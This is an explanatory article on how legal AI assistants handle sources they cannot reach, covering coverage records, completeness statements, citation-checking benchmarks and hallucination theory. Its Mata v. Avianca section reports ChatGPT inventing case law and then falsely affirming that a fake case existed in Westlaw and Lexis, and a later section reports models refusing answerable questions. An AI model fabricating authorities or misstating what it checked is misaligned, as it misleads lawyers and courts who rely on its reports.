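# Teaching language models to recognize when the sources a question needs are out of reach

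## What it means for a source to be out of reach

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights, also called parameters, until the model's predictions fit a very large body of documents. The weights retain much of what those documents report, so a trained model can state a good deal without looking anything up. This is its parametric knowledge. The weights stay fixed once training ends. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that the weights lack private information and anything more recent than the training.

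In some fields that excludes most of the documents that matter. An unreported court order, an agency's internal rule or a clause in a company's contracts can decide a question. A closed domain is a field whose deciding documents are mostly unpublished, restricted or proprietary. A source gap occurs when a question needs a document that the system cannot get, for whatever reason. The system can then abstain, which means declining to give a substantive answer because the evidence is missing or too weak, or confabulate, which means giving a fluent, specific answer that no available source supports. Confabulation is common, and it is hard for a reader to tell from a good answer.

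### A trial judge's orders

Suppose a law firm runs an assistant that searches an index of written opinions from appeals courts. A lawyer asks it how Judge Reyes, an invented trial judge in a California county, rules on motions to compel arbitration, which are requests to send a dispute to a private arbitrator instead of to trial. Judge Reyes has signed dozens of orders on such motions, but they are in the county court's files and none are in the index.

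Even ordinary documents can be out of reach. The overwhelming majority of American court cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions seldom reach Westlaw, one of the two big commercial databases of American law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025). Federal court records are easier to find because one government system, PACER, collects dockets and filings, while state courts have no equivalent. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes how CourtListener, a free legal database run by the nonprofit Free Law Project, is trying to narrow this gap. It has opinions from state courts and will soon add dockets and filings from courts in five states.

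The firm's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step fetches passages and the model answers from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the method under that name. The paper found that a pre-trained language model joined to a searchable index of Wikipedia wrote more specific and more factual text than a comparable model using only its weights.

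Before any question arrives, a typical search system cuts every document in its collection into passages, and a second, smaller model turns each passage *d* into a vector **v**(*d*), a long list of numbers. The smaller model has been trained to place passages with similar meanings close together. The stored vectors form the index. When the lawyer types a question *q*, the same kind of model turns it into a vector **v**(*q*). The system scores passages by their closeness to the question, often with the dot product **v**(*q*) · **v**(*d*), and passes the *k* best to the language model. In this method, called top-*k* search, the builder chooses *k* in advance, perhaps five or twenty.

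For the question about Judge Reyes, the top passages will probably look highly relevant, since they will come from appeals in arbitration disputes and several may name her. But they are a skewed sample, because in California a party can immediately appeal an order refusing to compel arbitration but generally not an order granting it. The refusals therefore reach the appellate court, and most of the grants do not. An assistant that summarized these passages faithfully could report, with real citations, that she usually refuses motions to compel arbitration when she usually grants them.

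Two ratios distinguish this failure from an ordinary search failure. Collection coverage is the share of all existing relevant documents that the collection holds. Retrieval coverage is the share of the relevant documents in the collection that the search returns. If the firm added 10 of the judge's 40 orders to the index and a search returned 8 of them, collection coverage would be 25 percent and retrieval coverage 80 percent. The lawyer would see the product of the two, or 20 percent of the orders. Before the firm adds any orders, collection coverage is zero and retrieval coverage is undefined, because the index contains no relevant documents for even a better search engine to find.

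### Six gaps that look alike

When a source is out of reach, a lawyer sees either a confident answer or a message that the assistant found nothing. At least six different situations can produce either result, and they call for different responses.

| What is wrong | In the example | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | The judge's orders were absent from the training documents | Search, and leave memory out of the answer |
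| The collection lacks the document | The index stops at appellate opinions | State what the index covers and refer the lawyer to a holder, such as the court clerk |
| The collection holds the document, but the search missed it | An opinion describes one of her rulings and calls her only "the trial court" | Search again in other words |
| Permissions hide the document | Copies of some orders sit in another client's file, closed to this lawyer | Ask for access, or point to whoever can grant it |
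| The tool or file is not connected | The firm pays for a docket service that nobody has linked to the assistant | Ask the lawyer to connect the service or upload the orders |
| The document does not exist | The lawyer asks about an order of last May that the judge never made | Correct the premise |

The gaps can also overlap. A fact that the model never learned does no harm if the search supplies it, which is the purpose of RAG. A document missing from the collection may be available through a service that the firm already pays for. The distinctions matter because the right response to one gap is often useless or harmful for another. Rephrasing a query will not find an order that the index does not hold. If the assistant reports that no such orders exist when a permission setting has hidden them, it has told the lawyer something false about the judge.

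*Beyond Retrieval Failure* (2026) studies multi-hop questions, which need facts from several passages, and separates evidence that a given retriever cannot reach from evidence that the system never searches for. The experiment kept the retriever, documents and language model the same and added only a running list of the sub-questions still open, along with the passages that supported each settled one. On MuSiQue, a standard set of multi-hop questions, cases of missing evidence fell from 382 to 234 with one retriever and from 383 to 274 with another. However, the system more often treated a sub-question as settled too early, and it also abstained more often. The result is still a good reason to try another search before reporting that a source is missing.

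Nonexistence is the hardest of the six to establish, because a failed search is equally consistent with the other five. Proving it requires a source that is complete for the period in question. If the county court kept a full register of Judge Reyes's rulings and it had no entry for last May, that would show the order doesn't exist, but the order's absence from an index of appellate opinions would not. Without such a register, the assistant can report only that it did not find the order.

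### Why the system gets no warning

Older kinds of lookup report when they find nothing. A web cache, which stores copies of pages under their addresses, reports a miss if it doesn't have the requested address. Top-*k* search, as Chen and colleagues stress, returns *k* passages even when the answer lies outside the index. It sorts the passages and returns the top of the list, however irrelevant those passages are. If the firm's index held only maritime cases, the question about Judge Reyes would still bring back *k* passages about ships.

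The retrieval score measures how closely a passage matches the question's topic. Treating a low best score as a miss would catch the maritime index, but it would help little in the actual example, where the passages score high because they are about the right judge and the right kind of motion. The orders are missing from a collection full of material on the same topic. The system therefore needs a separate check for whether the retrieved passages contain what a complete answer needs, a property called sufficient context.

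In *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026), a design for a search layer that many AI systems would share, Hua and Xiao try to make the idea of a miss meaningful again. A "semantic coverage miss" occurs when the estimated risk that an outside search would add fresh evidence, and so change the top *k*, exceeds a threshold set by the operator. They suggest estimating this risk from signals they call imperfect, including the spread of retrieval scores and a judgment of whether the evidence suffices. A cache can check whether it lacks a page, but here the operator has only a probability and has to decide how much risk to accept.

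Keyword search can make a missing source easier to notice, because a query that requires certain words can return nothing. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) tested this with 400 questions from each of three datasets, after removing the passages that supported the answers so that the right behavior was to refuse. A model that searched with explicit word constraints refused 82.8 percent of the time on average, against 76.7 percent for a model using hybrid search, which mixes keywords with vector similarity. It gave wrong, unsupported answers 8.3 percent of the time, against 12.8 percent. The paper argues that repeated failures under strict constraints are a clearer sign of absence than a stream of loosely related passages. That is plausible, but the gain is modest, and the test favors the method because deleting a passage often deletes the words the query requires. In the firm's index, a search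 for "Reyes" together with "compel arbitration" would still return the appeals.

Exact lookup works best for citations. Hicks describes a CourtListener tool that matches the citations in a brief against more than 18 million and flags those it cannot find. A flagged citation is absent from CourtListener, which is strong evidence that it is fake if it is to a published federal appeal, but much weaker evidence if it is to an unreported state order.

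Chen and colleagues tested whether 12 language models could recognize when a search had failed to find the answer. They told each model to reply that a question was unanswerable if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0 and 99.3 percent of the questions with insufficient evidence, and they refused up to 29.7 percent of the questions with adequate evidence. All 12 were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so these figures don't measure how the best current systems perform. They do show that a model told to abstain can still answer when it shouldn't or refuse when it should answer, and these errors have different consequences.

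### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known confabulation in law began when a lawyer lacked full access to a legal database. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, needed federal decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing. According to Judge Castel's opinion sanctioning the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, the firm practiced mainly in New York state courts and had no account with Westlaw or LexisNexis, the two big legal databases. It subscribed to a service called Fastcase, but its account had limited access to federal cases. Schwartz turned to ChatGPT, which he took for "a super search engine".

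The ChatGPT of early 2023 answered from parametric knowledge, without consulting a case database. Schwartz first asked it to argue the point, which it did without citing any cases. He then asked for case law in support, for specific holdings, and for more cases, each time assuming that such decisions existed. In Castel's words, the chatbot "complied by making them up". Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases and wrote that Mata had cited no existing authority for his position. An honest reply to the prompts would have questioned the premise, or at least reported that the system could not check it.

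By his own account, when Schwartz couldn't find one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, he thought, "Maybe it's unpublished," and "Maybe access is difficult to get." Those would be sensible guesses about a real decision in a closed domain, but this case was fabricated, and the guesses made that harder to recognize. The judge did not take the testimony at face value. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the cases after others had failed to locate them. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT's reply was that it was, and that Westlaw and LexisNexis had it. ChatGPT had no connection to either database, so it had no way to check what they contained.

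A complete record settled the matter. The clerk of the court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that no party of that name had appeared there since electronic filing began in 2010. The commercial databases were briefly less reliable. Castel had attached the fake opinion to his own as an appendix, and UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis both initially included its full text and added links to the citations inside it. They replaced the text with an image within a few days, but until then a search could have returned a nonexistent case from a reputable collection.

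### The State Farm filings

Three years later, a lawyer misunderstood how her AI tool worked. In August 2026, lawyers for a homeowner in Carson, California, told a Los Angeles court that filings by the insurer State Farm cited cases that did not exist. The suit concerns repairs after a house fire and is listed as *Meni-Siliga v. A's Contractor, Inc.* in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*. One of State Farm's lawyers confirmed seven nonexistent cases across eight filings, as well as wrong case titles and quotations that did not appear in the cases cited. She had used a legal AI product called Irys. She wrote that she had wrongly believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations internally, according to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*. The judge ordered an attorney for State Farm to pay $999.99,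 which is one cent below the amount that triggers a mandatory notice to the state bar, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*.

By her account, the firm had the right source but the tool could not access it. It is less clear what the tool did search. The commentator Markus Brinsa later read the product's documentation and reports in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that it describes a case search running on CourtListener and a separate citation check, with no Westlaw subscription required. He adds that this does not establish which features the lawyer had available or used. If the documentation applies to the version she had, she may have been able to search real case law within the product. Schwartz knew that his database was limited and looked for something else, but the State Farm lawyer, by her account, had no reason to think that anything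 was missing.

### What the count of court cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, has kept a public database of such incidents since April 2025. It held 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools. He also thinks the total is not large, all things considered.

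The figure counts court matters. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It does not cover all fake citations or all AI use in filings. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI in the same period, so the figure can't be converted into an error rate. A fabrication is counted only if someone noticed it and a judge then wrote about it, a limit that UNC Law Library calls "somewhat chilling".

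The count also has the same kind of coverage problem that makes the question about Judge Reyes unanswerable. At the start of June 2026 the database listed 1,058 American cases, about 720 of them federal and 340 from state courts, although state courts handle the vast majority of litigation. Part of that imbalance may be real, but much of it probably reflects which courts publish their decisions. Totals also differ between collections. As of that week, Lexis had attached its warning about fabricated citations to 889 decisions, and Westlaw had attached its own to 797.

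Measuring a hallucination rate requires a fixed set of questions and someone to grade every answer. Varun Magesh and colleagues did this for legal research products that use RAG, in a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library, and found hallucinations in 17 to 33 percent of responses. The products have changed since then, but they hallucinated even though they could retrieve real case law, which the ChatGPT that Schwartz used could not.

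## Recording what the system can and cannot reach

The assistant in the Judge Reyes example failed because no part of the system recorded that the index covered only appellate opinions, so neither the search step nor the language model could account for that limit. The first practical step is to write such limits down in a coverage record, a short structured description of a collection. The record lists the documents' sources, types, dates, and courts or offices, along with known gaps and the update lag, which is how long a new document takes to appear.

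Suppose the firm buys a register of Judge Reyes's rulings from the county court. The register gives the date, motion and outcome of each ruling but not the text of the order. The firm's record might then look like this:

| Documents | Dates | Status and known holes | Update lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published California appellate opinions | 1950 to the present | Complete, but the newest lack page numbers | One day for text, up to two years for page numbers |
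| Unpublished California appellate opinions | 2010 to the present | Partial, and thin before 2015 | One week |
| Register of Judge Reyes's civil rulings | January 2024 to June 2026 | Complete except for sealed cases | Single copy, made in July 2026 |
| Text of Judge Reyes's orders | None | Not held; the court clerk has them | None |
| Orders of other trial judges | Unknown | Unknown; a few arrive attached to briefs | Irregular |

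A record of what the system can reach needs an "unknown" status, because the people who maintain a collection often can't tell what is in it. Much of CourtListener comes from volunteers, and Free Law Project's *Specialized Data Sets* warns that "it's difficult to know where the data is deep or shallow". The record also needs separate entries for different types of document, since one part of an archive may be nearly complete when another has barely been started. Free Law Project's *Data Coverage* has separate pages for case law, federal filings, state filings and so on.

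A document's text and its citation can reach a database at different times. About 200 programs copy new opinions from court websites into CourtListener almost immediately, according to Palin's *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law* (2026). But lawyers usually cite an opinion by its volume and page in a printed series called a reporter, and those numbers don't exist until the volume is printed. Harvard's scans of the printed volumes end in 2018, so Free Law Project is now scanning the later ones. It had scanned about 200,000 pages by April 2026 and aims to reach 2.5 million by the fall. Until it finishes, a search can find some opinions by their words but not by their citations.

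Vendors' coverage statements are useful for building a coverage record, but the gaps, which the record needs most, may be in the small print. Midpage, which sells legal research software, describes its coverage as "Complete & up-to-date" and mentions gaps in some bankruptcy courts in a footnote.

### Consulting the record before searching

A router decides which source, if any, should receive a question. It can use the record in two steps. First, a language model extracts the attributes that the record is organized by, such as court, judge, document type and date. The question "How does Judge Reyes rule on motions to compel arbitration?" calls for trial orders by Reyes in the county court, with no limit on date. Then ordinary code compares these attributes with the rows of the table. Comparing dates and court names needs no judgment, so there is little reason to risk a model's errors.

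In the example, the router would find that the firm has no texts of her orders but has a complete register for two and a half years. The assistant could count the grants and refusals, give the register's dates, and refer the lawyer to the clerk for the reasoning. Without the register, it could at least report that her orders are outside the collection. This check should come before the search, because the appellate passages look so relevant that a model that has read them may treat the question as answerable.

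The first step is the weak point because the question never mentions that Reyes is a trial judge. A model that mistook her for an appellate judge would match the question to the first row, marked "complete", and the record would make a wrong answer look better supported. When the model can't fill in an attribute that matters, the router should treat coverage as unknown or ask the lawyer.

### Closed and open worlds

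If the router picks the right collection but the search finds nothing, the conclusion the system may draw depends on how it treats facts missing from the collection. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) defined two policies. The closed-world assumption treats a basic statement as false if the system cannot prove it from its database, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The closed-world assumption suits an airline's own database, where the lack of an entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse means that the flight doesn't connect them.

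Reiter also gave an example with four teachers and three students, in which the database records that *a* teaches A and B, *b* teaches B, and *c* teaches C. When asked who does not teach B, a closed-world system answers *c* and *d*. An open-world system returns an empty list, because *c* or *d* might teach B without the database recording it. Formally, a closed-world system adds to the database the negation of every basic fact that the database does not prove. Reiter noted that this presumes "no gaps in our knowledge" of the domain.

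The closed-world assumption can produce contradictions. If a docket shows only that either Judge Reyes or a colleague signed an order, the system can prove neither that she signed it nor that the colleague did, so it concludes that neither did, which contradicts the docket. Reiter showed that this can't happen in a consistent database of Horn clauses, a restricted form that doesn't allow "either this or that" entries.

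Most legal collections call for the open-world assumption, which *Machine Knowledge* (2020), on building large databases of facts, sums up as "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". A database with 500 Bob Dylan songs still has to answer "don't know" when asked whether he wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, unless it contains something that rules this out, such as the real composer's name. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) points out the drawback that a purely open-world system can never answer "no". A closed-world system, however, answers "no" when it should withhold judgment.

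Database researchers found a middle way in completeness statements, which declare that a specific part of a database is complete. *Query-driven Data Completeness Management* (2014) credits the idea to Motro, whose statements apply the closed-world assumption to some parts of a database and the open-world assumption to the rest. In the notation of Razniewski and colleagues, *K* is the available collection, *K*ⁱ is an ideal collection with nothing missing, and σ is a selection, such as "civil rulings by Judge Reyes in 2025". The collection is complete for σ when

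σ(*K*) = σ(*K*ⁱ).

In other words, collection coverage for that selection is 100 percent.

Nobody can inspect *K*ⁱ directly, so a completeness statement needs someone who can vouch for it, such as the clerk who keeps the register. A trustworthy total can also support one. If the court's annual statistics show 40 rulings and the register lists 40, the register is complete, provided that both counted the same thing. The partial completeness assumption is a riskier shortcut. It assumes that a database with one value for some property of a person has them all. Razniewski and colleagues report that this is often true of general databases, and it works well for birthplaces. It would fail badly for a judge's orders, because an index with one order would be treated as having them all.

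### When "there is no such order" is justified

The firm's register comes with a statement that it lists every ruling Judge Reyes made in an unsealed civil case from January 1, 2024, through June 30, 2026. A lawyer asks whether the judge compelled arbitration in May 2026 in *Harmon v. Delgado*, an unsealed civil case invented for this example. The assistant finds no such order in the register and can answer that none exists, because the statement covers both the case and the date.

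The lawyer then asks whether the judge compelled arbitration in the same case in August 2026. The search again finds nothing, but the register ends in June, so the assistant can report only that its copy doesn't reach August and that the clerk can check. The two answers differ because the completeness statement covers only the first question.

Many questions depend on more than one kind of record, and the system has to check each kind. *Complete Approximations of Incomplete Queries* (Corman, Nutt and Savković, 2024) uses a toy database of schools in the Italian province of Bolzano. The database is guaranteed to hold all primary schools, all pupils at schools in the district of Merano, and all learners of English at primary schools. A list of pupils at Merano's primary schools will therefore be complete, because the first guarantee covers the schools and the second covers the pupils. A list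 of only those pupils who are learning a language might omit someone learning French, because it also needs a record of what each pupil is learning, and the database guarantees that record only for English.

Corman and colleagues offer two ways to change a question that can't be answered completely. One is to narrow it until the answer is complete, for instance to pupils learning English, which is useful for statistics. The other is to widen it, for instance to all pupils at Merano's primary schools, which helps someone looking for a particular pupil, who must be on the longer list. Both would work on the register. If a lawyer asked how often Judge Reyes granted arbitration motions in 2026, the assistant could narrow the question to the first half of the year and give an exact count. If the lawyer wanted the court order in which she found an arbitration clause unfair, the assistant couldn't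 search for her reasons, but it could list all her arbitration rulings and say that the order is among them if she made it in the period covered.

### What American collections hold

The word "unpublished" misleads people about which court decisions are out of reach, because many unpublished decisions are easy to find. In the federal appeals courts, it means that the judges did not designate a decision for the *Federal Reporter*, the printed series of precedential opinions. *Missing Decisions* (McAlister, 2021) reports that about 88 percent of these courts' decisions on the merits are unpublished. They usually don't bind later courts, but lawyers can cite any issued since the start of 2007. Starting in 2001, a publisher printed them in a separate series. *Where U.S. Judges Find the Law* describes how Westlaw and Lexis also give decisions outside the printed volumes their own identifiers,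 containing "WL" or "LEXIS".

Because these decisions seemed accessible, scholars and lawyers assumed that the commercial databases had nearly all of them. McAlister compared Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law with the courts' own statistics. Of roughly 34,000 merits decisions in one twelve-month period, about 27 percent were missing from all three databases. In some years the share was as high as 40 percent. One missing decision, *Jones v. Gelb* (2017), revived a prisoner's claim against an officer who had pepper-sprayed him while he sat in restraints. Anyone who knew to look for it could get it from PACER, the federal courts' docket system, for a fee.

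McAlister traces the gap mainly to labels. When a court labels a decision an "opinion", PACER provides it free. Some courts label other decisions "judgments", and these stay behind the paywall even when they contain legal reasoning. The commercial databases take most of their material from free court websites and don't routinely pay PACER's fees. The missing decisions appear to disproportionately involve people without lawyers, criminal defendants and noncitizens, so the gap also skews the collection. The vendors seemed unaware of the gap, and a Lexis representative had written, "You should expect to find all US Courts of Appeals opinions online." These figures are several years old, and coverage may have improved, but they are a good reason to test a vendor's statement before copying it into a coverage record.

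CourtListener has more than 10 million opinions, according to Free Law Project, and an archive with dockets from nearly every federal case. The archive has the documents for only some of the docket entries. Even without the document, a docket entry can prove that an order exists. Free Law Project's *Case Law* puts CourtListener's coverage of precedential American case law above 99.9 percent. But "precedential" excludes most federal appellate decisions and nearly everything from state trial courts, so the figure doesn't help with Judge Reyes.

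*We Have Every Free PACER Opinion on CourtListener.com* (Lissner, 2017) is a better model for a completeness statement because it gives a source, a date and a limit. By August 2017, the project had collected every free written order and opinion in PACER, about 3.4 million documents from the federal district and bankruptcy courts. The collection is limited to free documents, so if a search of it finds nothing, the court may still have made an order that it didn't put in PACER's report of written opinions.

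### Canada's single database

Canada has come closer to a collection in which a failed search is evidence that a case does not exist. CanLII, a nonprofit maintained by the country's law societies, offers free judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage from 2001 on (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026, *Who Checks the Citations?*). One Canadian decision stated that checking whether an AI-supplied case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". An American court could not reasonably expect such a simple check from someone without a Westlaw subscription.

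CanLII still needs a coverage record for each court. According to a catalogue from the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies in London, CanLII has all decisions of the Superior Court of Quebec since September 2001 but only "a handful" from 1985 until then. For the Quebec Judicial Council, it has all decisions "supplied for publication" since 1998, which excludes any that the council kept back. Practice Source's *Canada's "legal data desert"*, a summary of a newspaper investigation, reports that judges decide what to publish, that courts send decisions to CanLII voluntarily, and that many decisions never become easily accessible. CanLII also did not allow access by AI agents when Liu, Stammbach and Henderson wrote *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, so an automatic citation checker could not run the simple search that a person could.

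### Agency rules

Finding a regulatory document may not be enough to tell whether it is still in force. Vaquill, a legal data vendor, has 153,850 notices from state registers across 24 jurisdictions. State registers are the official bulletins in which agencies print proposed, adopted and emergency rules. Vaquill keeps the notices separate from the codified rules, which are the operative text. Each notice has a field for whether it is still good law. The field is marked "unknown", with the instruction "Do not read it as a yes", when the publisher gives no signal.

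A model that finds an emergency rule in such a collection can therefore report that the agency printed it, but needs another source to confirm that it applies today. A failed search is even weaker evidence if the question is about an agency's internal guidance, such as a manual for inspectors. Agencies don't generally print those manuals in a register, so even a complete run of the register wouldn't show whether one exists.

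### The Princeton test of citation checkers

When a lookup fails, a citation checker has to decide whether the source doesn't exist or is only out of reach. Liu and colleagues, at Princeton, built a benchmark called LePhantomCite to test how well AI systems do this. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers were drafting with AI, and planted errors in half of them. The errors were citations to nonexistent cases, names attached to another case's citation, wrong page numbers, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They also added 300 model-written summaries of holdings and checked each against Westlaw. Of the 4,499 citations in the full set, 1,107 contained an error.

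The systems worked as agents, choosing one action after another. They could look up citations on CourtListener, read opinions and search the web, taking up to 30 steps or turns per excerpt. The researchers ran them on 390 of the entries, including 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find.

| System | Errors caught | Flags that were correct | Genuine but absent citations flagged as false |
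|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4% | 40.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 16.9% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0% | 28.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1% | 21.1% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.1% | 12.0% | 46.2% |

GPT-5 and Gemini caught every nonexistent case, but this result is less impressive because the researchers built the citations from case reporters that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*. The list of real reporters is short and public, so a model can safely assume that any reporter missing from it doesn't exist (the closed-world assumption). An invented page in a real series would be harder to catch.

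The last column shows the results of applying the same assumption to CourtListener. Gemini called about two-thirds of the genuine citations that were missing from it false. GPT-5 more often looked elsewhere. For example, when it couldn't find *Walters v. Benedict College*, a 2006 decision with a Westlaw number, it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the case. It confirmed 40 of the 132 citations through other sources and left 33 undecided, which is the right result when the evidence is insufficient. It never checked some others, including citations to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, an agency whose decisions have their own citation format. Claude Code had the fewest false alarms. It often searched for the opinion's content instead of its number, which can show that a case is real but not that the number is right.

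Missing open records also made page numbers harder to check, since for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis have them. About 20 percent of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. GPT-5 caught 52.8 percent of the wrong page numbers and Claude Code only 3.6 percent. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results to limited access, which must be a large part of the cause. But both systems could use CourtListener and the web, so the difference between them probably has more to do with how they searched.

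### How much a failed lookup proves

The slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is too strong once probabilities come in. A failed lookup is evidence that a citation is invented, and its strength depends on coverage. Let *p* be the share of citations that are invented and *c* the share of genuine citations that the lookup can find. If the lookup never finds an invented citation, then by Bayes' rule

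P(invented | not found) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

Suppose 5 percent of 10,000 citations are invented and the index holds 85 percent of genuine opinions. The lookup fails for all 500 invented citations and for 1,425 of the 9,500 genuine ones. Only about 26 percent of the citations it can't find are invented, so a checker that called them all fake would be wrong nearly three times out of four. If the index held 99 percent of genuine opinions, the lookup would fail for only 95 genuine citations, and the share of invented ones would rise to about 84 percent.

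| Genuine citations the lookup can find | If 1% are invented | If 5% are invented | If 20% are invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 85% | 6% | 26% | 63% |
| 99% | 50% | 84% | 96% |
| 99.9% | 91% | 98% | almost 100% |

The top row roughly matches a search for a state trial order in a national database, where a failed lookup leaves the probability almost unchanged. The bottom row is closer to checking a citation to a published federal appeal. A checker should therefore use the coverage record's figure for that type of document, not the average for the whole collection.

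In the Princeton data, CourtListener's lookup couldn't find 2,854 of the 27,949 citations in the original briefs, so *c* was about 90 percent. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT. The best, from 2024, invented or mismatched 1.23 percent of its citations, and the later GPT-5.1 invented or mismatched 6.57 percent. With these values for *p*, a citation that the lookup can't find would have roughly an 11 percent chance of being invented if it came from the first model, and 41 percent if it came from the second. Both figures are somewhat too high, because some mismatched citations have real numbers that the lookup would find.

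The value of *c* also depends on how well the lookup matches citations to opinions. Most of the 2,854 citations had Westlaw or Lexis identifiers, and CourtListener may have some of those opinions without the identifiers. If a collection has 99 percent of the opinions but can match only 86 percent of those to the citation a lawyer used, *c* is the product, about 85 percent. In that case, adding identifiers could improve the checker more than adding opinions.

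After a failed search in one database, a failed search in a second may add almost no evidence that the citation is invented. McAlister found that Westlaw, Lexis and Bloomberg Law lack many of the same decisions because they draw on the same free court websites. If two databases each had 85 percent of genuine opinions and their gaps were unrelated, both would lack only about 2 percent, and a citation missing from both would be invented about 70 percent of the time. For a federal case, the better second check is the court's own docket on PACER, where the decisions missing from all three databases can still be found.

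## Testing what the model knows about gaps in its training

A firm can write a coverage record for its index but not for a model's weights, because most developers keep their training text private and a model may retain little of a document it was trained on. If the assistant has no search tool, evidence of a gap has to come from the model itself, either from its answers or from the internal activity that produces them. Such evidence exists, but it is weakest for facts the model never saw, and those facts matter most in a closed domain.

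### Facts seen once and facts never seen

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, leads to errors even if every training document is correct. Part of their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern and so can't be worked out from other facts. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, but a private person's might appear only in one obituary. A question that the training data answers exactly once is a singleton. The singleton rate *sr* is the number of singletons divided by *N*, the number of training examples. In the simplified setting of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99 percent:

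error rate ≥ *sr* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

Here *m* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures miscalibration. For the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/*m*, δ is the difference between their total probability under the model and their total under the distribution that produced the training text. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

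For birthdays, *m* is 364. If a calibrated model were trained on a billion examples and 20 percent of them were singletons, the two middle terms would each subtract about half a percentage point, so at least about 19 percent of the model's responses would be wrong.

A model could memorize every singleton and still make this many errors. The singleton rate matters because the share of a sample seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next draw will be something new, a statistical result that Kalai and colleagues trace to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the training examples are singletons, roughly a fifth of further questions from the same source will concern facts that were not in the training data. A calibrated model answers those questions about as often as such questions are answered in the training text, and a guessed birthday is wrong 364 times out of 365.

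The theorem assumes that the questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, which isn't true of a lawyer's questions about unreported orders. Every one of them may concern a fact the model saw zero times in training, whatever the singleton rate. A model that guesses among *k* equally likely answers will be right one time in *k*. It will almost never guess a docket number correctly, but if judges grant and refuse motions equally often, it will be right half the time about whether Judge Reyes granted one. The bound is useless for these two-way questions, because *m* is 1 and the formula subtracts 2. Guesses are also harder to detect on these questions, because a lawyer who checks a few answers may find them correct.

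A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Books and articles are usually mentioned in many places, yet models are known to invent references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing exact titles.

A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the work, that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. For this model, δ in the formula equals the share of the training distribution that gives a real answer. That share includes the singletons, so apart from sampling error, δ is at least as large as *sr*, and the bound falls to zero or below. The theorem therefore doesn't make confabulation inevitable in a finished product, but to avoid it, the product has to abstain more often than the text it learned from. Most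 tests discourage this by giving an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer. The product also needs a signal that distinguishes the questions it should abstain on from those it should answer.

### Four signals of missing knowledge

Token probability is the cheapest signal. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities of the *n* tokens it chose gives a score for the whole answer:

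score = (1/*n*) Σ log *p*(token *t* | question and earlier tokens).

A low score means that the model found its own answer unlikely. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the score can separate right answers from wrong ones, using a model with 7 billion parameters. Half the answers in each test set were wrong, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. A single cutoff on the score classified 76 percent of answers correctly on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 64 percent on NQ-Open, which is drawn from questions people typed into a search engine.

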